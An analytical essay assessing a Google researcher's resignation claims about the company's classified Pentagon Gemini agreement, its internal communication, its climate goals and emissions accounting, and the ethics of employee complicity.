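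Defenders of such work could argue that better analysis also protects innocent people. An agency that understands an email has less reason to suspect its author, and Gemini might recognize the groundwater conference faster than a tired analyst would. This is a fair point about accuracy, but the objection remains that the hydrologist has done nothing to deserve a profile.

Google could have asked for a clause against this kind of profiling. Alex Turner, who wrote *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, proposed a limit that would have protected people of any nationality.

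### How likely is it?

The pressure on European universities and large-scale American surveillance of foreigners are both well documented, and the Pentagon has Gemini on classified networks. But no public evidence connects them. Nobody has published a case in which an American agency used Gemini to study a European researcher, or shown that the NSA uses it under this agreement. Secrecy would probably hide such a case, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

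The word "directly" is the hardest part of Mayrhofer's claim to defend. An analyst would need a lawful reason to single him out, and public criticism is not one. His expertise in phone encryption might interest an intelligence agency more than his opinions do, but that is a guess. It is much more plausible that American agencies use some kind of AI to process emails from some European researchers, because those researchers have written to someone the agencies are watching. Whether that AI is Gemini may depend on which supplier a particular office uses.

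## Were Google's employees told about the agreement?

Google does not seem to have told its employees about the agreement directly. Many knew from the press that the company was negotiating with the Pentagon, and researchers at Google DeepMind discussed it among themselves for two months. But they learned of the signing from news reports, and the internal memo that came closest to an announcement apparently did not mention it. So Mayrhofer is largely right that management did not tell employees about the agreement. His claim that nobody debated it is too broad, although staff mostly debated it without the managers who made the decision.

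Mayrhofer writes that none of this was "debated or communicated within the company" and that he heard nothing through internal channels, so he relies on press coverage, including a May Business Insider article about Google's defence work, which he calls a "doubling-down". His complaint is credible mainly because people who build Gemini describe the same thing. His experience alone would prove little, since he worked part-time and far from the cloud business.

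### What staff knew before the signing

Google had been fairly open about its general direction. At a DeepMind town hall in January 2026, staff asked how partnerships with the Pentagon and the robot maker Boston Dynamics fit the company's AI policies, according to TelecomLive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, answered that Google had a "robust process" for reviewing such uses. TechSpot reports that he also said the company was "leaning more" into national security work. Hassabis said he was comfortable with this and mentioned cybersecurity and biosecurity.

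DeepMind's staff were able to question two of their leaders three months before the agreement. But cybersecurity and biosecurity are among the least controversial work an AI company can do for a government. Neither answer, as reported, gave staff reason to expect a contract that allows any lawful use on classified networks. Mayrhofer worked in another part of Google and probably did not attend.

In late February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, Alex Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to support Anthropic. He pointed to press reports that Google was close to a similar deal, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. Meanwhile, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, senior managers repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon and asked employees to trust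 them. Turner remembers the same assurances and wrote a memo explaining why he did not believe them.

The managers may have been sincere, since not all of them would have known how the talks were going. But a wrong assurance can do more harm than silence, because employees who believed it had less reason to object while an objection might still have mattered.

In mid-April The Information reported that Google and the Pentagon were discussing a classified agreement. More than 600 employees then signed the letter to Pichai, which referred to that reporting, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They wrote that they were deeply concerned by "ongoing negotiations" with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), published at 12:10 p.m. Washington time on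 27 April. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day.

Transformer described the agreement as a "complete surprise" to employees, which fits the signing better than the talks. Hundreds of people knew that Google was negotiating, but they had little idea how close it was to signing.

### The "proudly" memo

Transformer reports that Google did not tell its staff when it signed the agreement, and that they learned of it from news articles shared in group chats. Turner read about it at 11:45 p.m. in a Signal group chat.

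The closest thing to an official explanation came from Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Walker sent staff a memo on Tuesday 28 April, the day after the signing, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, adding that it was important to support national security in a thoughtful and responsible way. He gave several reasons:

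- Google had done classified work before, for example on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare.
- Governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security.
- Working with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology.

Walker also wrote that AI tools were "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He said Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

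The memo apparently did not name the agreement. The Financial Times presents the memo as a defence of the decision to sign, but none of the passages it quotes mentions a new contract. The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Miller (2026) writes in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Walker did not directly confirm that the contract existed.

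The date is less certain. Transformer describes a note from Walker in the middle of a routine internal newsletter on Monday, in which he supported a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI without mentioning that a deal was coming. This could be the same text or an earlier one. The discrepancy might be due to the time difference, since Monday evening in California is already Tuesday in London, where the Financial Times and DeepMind are based.

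Employees who had followed the news would have recognized the memo as a reply to their protest. Others would have learned only that Google does some military work and has reservations about two uses. Neither group could have learned from the quoted passages that the Pentagon could use Gemini for any lawful purpose, that Google had no veto, or that it had agreed to help adjust the safety filters. The comparison with other laboratories was also selective, since it fitted OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, which had lost its government business by refusing such terms. Walker's point about open-source AI is valid in that the Pentagon does have alternatives, but it doesn't explain why Google should supply a more capable model with so few conditions.

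The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that a week after the signing, many employees still didn't know about the agreement and some hadn't heard of the protest letter. This is one person's estimate, but it is plausible because nobody had announced the agreement. The researcher suspected that management hoped people would move on.

### What leaders said afterwards

On 28 April, a Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had amended its Pentagon contract, which is more than Walker seems to have told the staff.

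Transformer reports that Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said nothing publicly about the agreement when the news broke, though both posted that day about the 20th anniversary of Google Translate. Dean's silence stood out because he had publicly criticized mass surveillance two months earlier. It is unclear whether Pichai, Hassabis or Walker later answered employees' questions about the agreement at a staff meeting.

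By October, Google was defending its procedures. It told the BBC that employees had channels for raising concerns safely and that it had strict rules against retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article about the BBC's report. But Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had just resigned from DeepMind, told the BBC that people felt watched and were afraid of retaliation and of harming their careers. Mayrhofer's complaint is about what management tells employees, which channels for raising concerns don't address even if they work as Google says.

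### How internal debate changed after Project Maven

Mayrhofer contrasts this with the company he joined, where the founders took difficult questions every week. Google's handling of its 2018 decision not to renew the Project Maven contract partly supports his memory. Diane Greene announced the decision at "Weather Report", the cloud division's weekly meeting. *Google Plans Not to Renew Its Contract for Project Maven* (Conger, 2018) reports that she told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. The dispute had already "fueled heated staff meetings", according to a New York Times report quoted in Scientific American's *How Google Could Help End War*.

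Google was not especially open about Maven at first, though. The protests began after news of the project emerged, according to Fortune (2018). Greene also had a concession to announce, which is easier than defending an unpopular contract. The clearer difference is that in 2018, once employees knew, they could argue with each other and with managers on a large scale.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks the company learned from that experience. She told Fortune that it "started to crack down on internal communication". She said it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organizing became harder. She probably heard much of this from former colleagues, since she had resigned over Maven. Her view of Google's motive is an inference, but other reports confirm that the company took more control of its forums.

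In October 2019, shortly before an all-staff meeting, Google removed questions about a controversial new hire from Dory, a website where employees vote on what they want management to address. Business Standard's *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold* reports that moderators also deleted at least two critical posts from an internal message board. In early 2026, employees who wanted Google to stop working with the US immigration agency ICE accused the company of censoring their posts on Memegen, a company-wide forum, and ignoring their request for a town hall, according to BITM's *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* reports that staff have also said they are not allowed to discuss ICE, or whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, on internal forums.

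Google had some good reasons for moderation. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud Over War* reports that during the war in Gaza, employees voted down posts they disagreed with so that others would not find them. Moderators called this kind of coordinated voting a "bullying tactic". They also deleted posts by Noam Shazeer, one of Google's most valued AI researchers, after arguments about transgender identity and Gaza, according to Varnham O'Regan and Woo's *Google’s $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company’s Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts*. Rules against abuse still allow a serious debate about military contracts, but removing questions to management before a staff meeting is much harder to justify.

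Debate continued, but in smaller groups. Turner's post reached only DeepMind. He understood that Google disapproved of organizing through large internal channels, so he wrote privately about a petition to the people who had responded with a heart. When debate happens this way, several hundred people can follow a controversy closely while an engineer in another division hears nothing. Mayrhofer could therefore describe his own experience accurately and still be wrong that no debate took place.

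### What could Google have kept confidential?

Mayrhofer's phrase "debated or communicated" combines two complaints, that management did not consult staff before deciding and that it did not announce the decision. Critics also want Google to disclose the contract's terms. Google had different reasons for confidentiality in each case.

Google had almost no excuse for not telling its staff about the agreement after signing it. Google and a Pentagon official confirmed its existence to Bloomberg the next day, and EconoTimes notes that the Pentagon publicly named Google among its suppliers on 1 May. A three-sentence email to all staff would have revealed nothing new to an adversary. Commercial confidentiality might have justified silence during the talks, but not for three weeks afterwards.

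Whether Google should have consulted its employees is harder to judge. Companies don't normally ask their staff to approve contracts, and Google's managers had reason to fear leaks. Business Insider had obtained a recording of the January town hall, according to Claw Times. If managers had told employees which terms they would accept as a last resort, the Pentagon might have read about it in the press. That is a good reason to keep a negotiating position secret, but Google could still have asked employees more general questions, such as whether Gemini should run on networks Google cannot monitor and which uses a contract should forbid.

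The Slop reports that Liguori signed the April letter because there had been no internal discussion of red lines for classified use. She presumably meant a discussion with management, since her colleagues had been talking about red lines for weeks. At the beginning of April, Turner sent Hassabis a detailed proposal for contract limits. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment. A response would have shown employees that someone had considered their objections, even if Google had rejected every suggestion and signed anyway.

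Google could not tell ordinary employees which military units use Gemini, for what operations or with what data, if the government has classified that information. Companies also normally keep prices and technical security arrangements confidential. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on use. OpenAI published part of its own Pentagon contract, so a supplier can evidently disclose some terms of this kind. Google could have asked the Pentagon for permission to show its staff the clauses on surveillance, weapons, vetoes and safety filters, but it is not known whether it did.

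After the signing, employees who opposed the agreement turned to demanding more transparency and better oversight, two people close to them told the Financial Times. Google could let a group of employees review the general rules without showing them classified material. To check how the Pentagon uses Gemini, the group would need security clearances and the Pentagon's consent.

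## Did Google drop its climate goal because of AI?

Google stopped claiming to be carbon-neutral in 2023, but AI was probably not the main reason. It kept a stricter goal of net-zero emissions by 2030. It still has that goal in December 2026, but it has softened the wording, and its emissions are rising fast. AI accounts for much of the recent rise. Mayrhofer writes that management "quietly abandoned" its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy AI models use. His account is inaccurate about 2023 but fairly close to what has happened since.

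### Carbon neutrality, net zero and round-the-clock clean power

A company can call itself carbon-neutral without cutting its own emissions if it pays others to cancel them out, usually by buying carbon credits. Each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has removed from the air or avoided emitting, for example by protecting a forest. ESG Dive reports that Google claimed to be carbon-neutral on this basis from 2007 to 2022.

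Net zero requires a company to cut its own emissions as far as it can and then remove as much carbon from the air as it still emits. In 2021, Google set a goal of reaching net zero by 2030. Google's *Environmental Report 2024* (2024) describes a plan to halve the combined emissions of the company's operations and suppliers from 2019 levels and neutralize the rest.

Pichai had also set a goal in 2020 for Google to run on carbon-free electricity at every hour of the day, on every grid it uses, by 2030. Since 2017 Google has bought as much renewable electricity each year as it consumes, but this doesn't meet the hourly goal, because a solar farm produces nothing at night, when a data centre has to use whatever the local grid supplies. Measured by the hour, only about 65 percent of Google's electricity was carbon-free in 2025, almost the same as the year before.

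By its own account, Google had been carbon-neutral for years, and it had already set itself a harder goal. Its management therefore had no goal of *becoming* carbon-neutral to abandon.

### What Google dropped in 2023

Mayrhofer's source is a July 2024 Fortune article, *Google unceremoniously dropped its promise of carbon neutrality*. Roytburg (2024) reports that Google stopped claiming to be carbon neutral after its pursuit of AI caused a spike in emissions. She adds that Google was now aiming for net zero, which Mayrhofer leaves out.

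Her evidence that AI caused the spike is weaker than it looks. She quotes Google on the "increasing energy demands from the greater intensity of AI compute" as if this explained the past rise. Google was writing about the future in that passage, warning that reducing emissions might be hard as it put AI into more products. Google attributed the rise so far to data centres' energy use and to its suppliers.

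The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Google's emissions were 9.7 million tonnes in 2019, 12.6 million in 2022 and 14.3 million in 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came by the end of 2022, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before Google launched Gemini. The chatbot boom cannot explain that part of the increase, though Google was already using older kinds of AI in its products.

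Higher emissions would not have forced Google to give up the claim, because it could have bought more credits. Its own operations emitted about 3.5 million tonnes in 2023. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, offsetting all of that would have cost about $35 million, which is very little for Google.

A more likely reason is that cheap carbon credits had lost credibility. Critics doubted that paying villages to protect their forests cancels out a data centre's emissions, and Roytburg suggests that the net-zero goal may help Google avoid this criticism. Google said it wanted a more "certain" and "scalable" effect. If so, the change made Google's emissions reporting more honest, since the company no longer uses credits to offset the emissions it reports.

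The word "quietly" is reasonable because Google disclosed in an 86-page report that it was no longer "maintaining operational carbon neutrality" and declined an interview request from NPR (2024) about the report.

### Do the 2030 goals still stand?

Google has not officially dropped its climate goals, but it has made them less prominent and less definite. Its sustainability website had a headline pledge to reach net zero by 2030 in June 2025 but had removed it by July, according to a Canada's National Observer investigation summarized in Slashdot's *Google Deletes Net-Zero Pledge From Sustainability Website*. The pledge remained in the appendix of that year's environmental report, and Google said it still aimed for net zero, Notebookcheck reports. Google now calls both of its 2030 goals "moonshots". *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner on climate* (Webber, 2026) says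 the company was confident of reaching them six years ago.

A later change of wording matters more. In 2024 Google aimed to halve its emissions "by 2030". *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a page on Google's data centre website, says "over time" instead, but keeps the 2030 deadline for net zero. If the new wording is taken literally, Google could fail to halve its emissions by 2030 and still declare itself net-zero by buying enough carbon removal. That would be close to its old carbon neutrality, but with better credits. The change seems to have attracted little notice, since ESG Dive and *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, published by Trellis, both still give 2030 as the deadline for halving emissions.

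Google's goal of halving its emissions by 2030 looks out of reach in any case. It would have to cut them by more than 70 percent from their 2025 level in five years. Its carbon removal contracts cover a total of 1.38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a tenth of what it emits in a year.

Google has not withdrawn its climate goals, although Kate Brandt (2026), its chief sustainability officer, admits in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that reaching them "is getting harder". In September, S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) still described the company as firmly committed in public. Meta, by contrast, is openly reconsidering its own 2030 goal, according to *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026).

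### Emissions and electricity since 2019

Google publishes an environmental report every summer about the previous year. The last three give these figures for the emissions that count towards its goal:

| Report | Year covered | Emissions (million tonnes) | Change on previous year | Change since 2019 | Growth in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 14.3 | +13% | +48% | 17% (data centres) |
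| 2025 | 2024 | 11.5 | +11% | about +53% | 27% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 14.5 | +18% | +81% | 37% |

The drop from 14.3 to 11.5 million tonnes comes from a change in what Google counts. In the 2025 report, Google began to leave out some purchases that it considers peripheral to its business or beyond its influence, and it lowered the 2019 baseline to match. (The 53 percent is a calculation from the growth rates in the 2026 report.) With everything included, emissions were about 15.2 million tonnes in 2024 and 18.8 million in 2025. The 2025 total is the sum of the figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet.

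Electricity use has grown even faster, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Alphabet used 44 million megawatt-hours of energy in 2025, most of it electricity, compared with the roughly 48 million megawatt-hours of electricity Greece uses in a year. Data centres use nearly all of Google's electricity. Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025) lists the same growth rate, 27 percent, for data centres alone as for the whole company.

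### Two ways to count emissions from electricity

Companies have two ways to calculate the emissions from the electricity they buy. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method also accounts for the company's contracts for clean power.

Suppose a Google data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Under the location-based method, its emissions are 40,000 tonnes. Now suppose Google has a contract for 90,000 of those megawatt-hours from a wind farm on the same grid. The market-based method counts the contracted electricity as emission-free and applies the grid's average only to the remaining 10,000 megawatt-hours, which gives 4,000 tonnes, even though the data centre draws the same power from the same grid.

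Alphabet's location-based total for 2025 was 15.1 million tonnes, and its market-based total was 2.8 million. Most of the gap comes from North America, where clean power contracts reduce the total from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million. In Asia Pacific, where Google has trouble finding clean power to buy, they reduce it only from 2.2 million to 1.9 million.

Google uses the market-based figure for its climate goal, and by that measure its emissions from electricity fell by 3 percent in 2025. They rose by about a third by the location-based measure, from roughly 11.3 million tonnes in 2024.

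The Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accused Google of obscuring its real emissions by "only reporting market-based emissions", according to Computer Weekly. "Only" is wrong, because Google also publishes location-based emissions, but its headline claims do rely on the lower, market-based total. The market-based method has a good case behind it, since it rewards companies for signing long contracts that help developers finance new wind and solar farms. The location-based method better reflects how much electricity Google's computers take from grids that still burn coal and gas, which is closer to Mayrhofer's complaint.

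### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Google doesn't publish how much of its electricity goes to AI. In its 2025 report, it stressed that AI was not the only cause of growth in its electricity use and also named Google Cloud, Search and YouTube. These overlap with AI, because cloud customers rent computers to run AI and Search now shows AI-written answers.

By a crude estimate, AI accounted for a little over half of the growth in Google's electricity use in 2025. Electricity use grew 17 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in 2025. If everything except AI had kept growing at the 2023 rate, it would account for 17 of the 37 percentage points, and AI for the other 20. AI's true share could be higher, since AI already contributed to growth in 2023, or lower if other cloud services also grew faster.

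The emissions that count towards Google's climate goal rose by about 2.2 million tonnes in 2025. The whole increase came from suppliers, because emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2 percent. Google attributes the suppliers' increase mainly to making and transporting computer hardware and building data centres. Axios names AI chips and servers as the main cause.

By Google's own method, the latest rise in emissions came from making the machines and the buildings for them, whereas Mayrhofer attributes it to the energy AI models use. The location-based method supports him better, with emissions from electricity rising by about 3.8 million tonnes in a single year, more than the increase from suppliers.

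### Google's defence

Brandt's main answer is that Google's emissions would have been much higher without its efforts. In 2025 Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy, its highest annual total. Its data centres use 83 percent less energy on cooling and other overheads than the industry average. Google estimates that efficiency and clean power avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions that year, and that its footprint would otherwise have been five times as large.

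The contracts are a substantial achievement, but the estimate of avoided emissions overstates Google's progress. It compares Google with an imaginary company that does the same amount of computing without these improvements. No company would have run that much AI on inefficient machines, because the electricity would have cost too much. Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it.

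Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* also reports that the energy needed for a typical Gemini text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. One prompt now takes about 0.25 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds. Nobody outside Google has verified the figure. If it is right, a billion such prompts a day would use only about 0.2 percent of Alphabet's energy. Simple chats are therefore a poor guide to AI's total energy use, which also includes training the models and heavier tasks such as making videos.

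Brandt blames much of the remaining problem on electricity grids, which are not getting cleaner as fast as Google is building for AI. Long waits for grid connections and a shortage of clean power in Asia are largely outside Google's control, but Google chooses how fast it expands. Brandt told Trellis that the company had not ruled out powering new data centres with natural gas in the short term.

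### A secondary grievance

Mayrhofer's claim would have been better supported if he had written that Google was weakening its net-zero goal while its AI expansion drove up emissions. Much of the evidence for that was public when he wrote, but the strongest figures came out on 30 June 2026, six weeks after the date on his letter.

Climate was probably not why Mayrhofer left. He stayed at Google for almost two years after the Fortune article appeared, and resigned three weeks after the company signed the Pentagon agreement. The climate charge is part of his broader criticism that management gives up commitments when they get in the way of AI, but his objection to military work doesn't depend on it.

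## Is an employee responsible for a contract he does not work on?

An employee has only a small responsibility for a contract he does not work on, and only once he knows about it. Mayrhofer's work on phone security helped Google as a whole and may have indirectly helped the Pentagon a little, but colleagues who build Gemini contribute far more. His resignation makes good sense as an act of personal conscience, but it is harder to show that he had a duty to resign, or that everyone else at Google has one.

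### The argument in three steps

Mayrhofer wrote that he could not support the US military's actions "directly or transitively". "Transitively" is a mathematician's word for a relation that carries over along a chain. If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Anna is taller than Carla. Mayrhofer suggests that support works in the same way: he supports Google, Google supports the Pentagon, and so he supports what the Pentagon does. He doesn't set this out formally, but his reasoning has roughly three steps:

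1. Offensive war is wrong, and the US military wages it.
2. People who work for a company support what it sells, even if they work on something else.
3. Someone who supports a wrong in this way has to stop, which for an employee means resigning.

The attacks on Venezuela and Iran are good evidence that the US military wages offensive war. The rest of the argument is about ethics.

### Is Mayrhofer a pacifist?

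In an internal letter that Business Insider quotes, Mayrhofer calls himself a pacifist but adds in brackets that strictly defensive action is "somewhat more nuanced". Strict pacifists reject all war, including war against an invader. Some think killing is always wrong, and others think modern war inevitably kills too many innocent people. Someone who accepts that an invaded country may fight back is not a pacifist in this sense.

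Mayrhofer doesn't go quite that far, since "more nuanced" could mean only that he would want to look at each case. Either he is a pacifist with doubts, or he opposes wars of aggression and uses the word "pacifist" loosely. His position is close to the UN Charter's, which makes his first step easier to accept, because one can agree with it without wanting to abolish armies.

The exception for defence is hard to apply to AI. The same image analysis can find an invader's tanks or pick targets for a surprise attack, so a company can hardly sell a general-purpose model for defence only. Mayrhofer avoids this problem by basing his refusal on the military's conduct. He will not "personally work for militaries engaging in offensive warfare", whatever the task.

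This rule is simple but very broad. Taken literally, it would rule out helping the US military with its hospitals. And if indirect support counted as much as direct support, he should have left Google earlier. The United States had invaded Iraq long before he joined, and Google was already supplying Gemini for the Pentagon's unclassified work after the boat strikes had begun.

He could reply that the agreement brought Gemini much closer to the fighting, and that the wars of early 2026 had made the customer worse. Both replies are sensible, but they rely on differences of degree, which don't matter if responsibility is strictly transitive.

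### The case for supplying democratic militaries

TechSpot reports that Demis Hassabis argued at the town hall in January 2026 that it made sense to support democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity. He had told Perrigo a year earlier that Google's help in such areas was "very important for the West".

The argument also applies beyond cybersecurity. Authoritarian states will use AI in their armed forces whatever Google does. If democracies fall behind, they may be unable to deter an attack or to win the kind of defensive war that Mayrhofer might accept. Mayrhofer also benefits from the American military he refuses to help, because he lives in a neutral country almost surrounded by NATO members, whose security has depended on American power for decades.

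Better software might also save civilians. Bob Work, the founder of Project Maven, conceded in 2018 that Google's work might end with the military "taking a shot", but said it could easily save lives. He thought the employees who opposed it had created a moral problem for themselves. The strike on the school in Minab gives some support to his claim about saving lives, since a careful comparison of recent satellite images could have shown that the building was a school.

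Alex Turner accepts Hassabis's whole picture of the world for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. A company can help democracies defend themselves and refuse some uses of its technology, he argues, so it doesn't have to choose between meeting every demand and abandoning the West. The 25-page proposal he sent to Hassabis was meant to show how. It contained two limits:

- The military may not use the AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement.
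- Nobody may use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already specific subjects of an investigation.

Logistics, research, missile defence and much intelligence analysis would remain unrestricted. A neutral auditor would check compliance with the targeting rule, and Google could drop the limits once Congress passed substantial laws on the same uses.

Turner is right that the need for strong militaries is a reason to supply them, but not to give up every limit. He admits that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, and says Google could then have walked away. The West would probably have lost little, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. The argument for supplying democracies applies much more strongly to technology companies as a group than to any one of them.

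The two men resigned over the same agreement but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Turner signed the employees' letter of April 2026, although he thought that refusing all classified contracts was the wrong limit to set. Mayrhofer objected to the customer, regardless of the terms. Turner's limits would probably not have satisfied him, because an army can fight an illegal war even if a human approves every shot.

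### Does it matter whether he made a difference?

Mayrhofer's second step is the weakest as he states it. If support passes along a chain without getting weaker, it also reaches the caterer who runs Google's canteens and the person who clicks on an advertisement. Philosophers who study complicity (sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits) limit the chain in two main ways. The first is to consider whether a person takes part in a joint project, and the second is to consider whether the person contributes to the wrong.

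The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz takes the first approach. He holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. So many aircraft took part that a single airman could truthfully say just as many people would have died without him. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a summary of his argument, says the airman still has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. He ought, for instance, to feel regret and remember what happened.

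Two of Kutz's other examples are closer to Google's situation. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, researches a technology that will probably go into weapons, in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Each might claim to be responsible only for a small technical task. Kutz rejects this excuse because their tasks make sense only as part of the larger project.

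A Gemini researcher is much like Kutz's engineer, because the Pentagon uses the model the researcher helped build. The comparison fits Mayrhofer less well, because encrypting a phone is useful without any military project and, as far as anyone knows, nothing he did for Android went into Gemini. Mayrhofer took part both in securing Android, which is harmless, and in running Google, which sells AI to the Pentagon, so his responsibility under Kutz's theory depends on which group one considers.

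Herlinde Pauer-Studer objects to Kutz for a different reason. She thinks psychology is the wrong test because some people deceive themselves so well that they can keep up the excuse without inner conflict. She asks whether people can coherently describe their professional role as harmless, given the rules and aims of their institution. Her main example is an SS judge, whose profession was inseparable from a criminal organisation. By that standard, an Android security engineer can make a good case that the role is harmless. The job is to keep attackers out, including governments and Google's own staff, and its rules would be the same if Google had no military customers.

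### How much did he contribute?

Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take the second approach. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they distinguish contributing to a project from joining it. A man who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without becoming a Scout. In a later summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) write that complicity requires a contribution that is at least potentially causal, so membership alone is not enough.

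According to a reader's extracts, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, holds that a person who contributes to another's wrongdoing has "a case to answer" if three minimum conditions are met. The contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. The person must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that it contributes to what the other party is doing. The person must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that the other party is doing wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose is not necessary. A person who meets all three conditions may still have a good answer.

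Before the end of April 2026, Google had not signed the agreement, so Mayrhofer could not have known about it and was not complicit in it. After he read the news, he met the knowledge conditions for complicity, at least by his own view of the Pentagon's wars. Whether he was complicit from then on depends on whether his work contributed anything.

It contributed in two indirect ways. Zora, in *GBye From Zora*, answers the excuse of working on a harmless open-source project by pointing out that Google paid for the work because it could profit from it. Zora was protesting about the war in Gaza, but the answer applies to Android too, since much of it is open source and Google makes money from it. Some of that money pays for Gemini. A respected security expert also lends the company a good name, which helps it recruit and win customers. (Soldiers carry Android phones as well, so his encryption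 protects them along with everyone else, but it did so long before the agreement.)

These contributions are real but very small. According to Lepora and Goodin's general formula, blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much the contribution adds, and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An illegal war is very bad, and Mayrhofer knew what he was doing, but he shared none of the Pentagon's purposes and added almost nothing. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives a contrasting example of an essential contribution, in which someone smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin who could not otherwise commit the murder. The Pentagon would not realistically lose Gemini because Mayrhofer, an adviser in Linz, stopped working on phones.

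The formula also suggests that some people are more responsible than Mayrhofer. An engineer who trains Gemini contributes more than he did, and one who loosens a safety filter at the Pentagon's request so that a particular operation can go ahead contributes far more than either.

Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would be stricter. He extends Kutz's principle to anyone who knowingly takes part in a collective wrong, even if they have no effect on the outcome. That might cover every Google employee who knows about the agreement. Lepora and Goodin's approach seems better for a company as large as Google, because it can explain why an Android engineer and a Gemini engineer are in different positions. It also fits Mayrhofer's plan to give up only the AI work during his notice period, since in practice he too treated direct support as worse than indirect support.

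### George the chemist

Even if Mayrhofer was slightly complicit, he might still have been right to stay. Lepora and Goodin think it can be right on balance to contribute to a wrong for the sake of a greater good. Mayrhofer told Business Insider that his decision was hard only because he was weighing the good he could still do within Android security against tolerating the military work.

Williams (1973) invented a similar dilemma in *A critique of utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find a job, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that someone else will do the work if George refuses, probably with more enthusiasm.

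Utilitarianism is the theory that people should do whatever produces the best overall results. Williams thinks it implies that George should take the job, as Florida International University's lecture notes on Williams explain, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), Williams objects that the theory makes George responsible for what other people do and leaves no room for his integrity. Williams uses "integrity" to mean a person's ability to live by the convictions that matter most to them. George's opposition to chemical weapons isn't really a conviction if he has to drop it whenever doing so would produce better results.

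Mayrhofer could afford to say no, which made his choice easier than George's. But it was also harder, because George would have had to develop weapons, while Mayrhofer had to give up work that he believed in and that protected billions of people in order to avoid a distant connection with something bad.

A critic could call Mayrhofer's resignation self-indulgent because it keeps his conscience clean but harms Android users. The harm is uncertain but probably small, because Android has an established security team and he planned to continue his research outside Google. The greatest loss may be his habit of treating Google itself as a possible attacker, which is more useful inside the company than outside.

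Williams's argument explains why Mayrhofer was entitled to leave despite these drawbacks. Mayrhofer had a long-held conviction that he should not work for armies that wage offensive war. "I don't see how I could not resign," he wrote. But integrity gives different people different reasons. An Android engineer who thinks the US military does more good than harm could stay without betraying their convictions, and even one who hates the agreement may care more about protecting users. The third step of Mayrhofer's argument therefore holds for him and for people with similar convictions, but it doesn't establish a general duty to resign.

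### Leaving or speaking up

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways of responding when an organisation gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things from within, which he called voice. He noticed that the two can work against each other, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively.

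Resignations could seriously weaken internal opposition to military work at Google. If everyone who signed the employees' letter of April 2026 had resigned over the agreement, the company would have lost more than 600 people willing to object to the next one. That might have pleased managers who wanted fewer arguments about such work.

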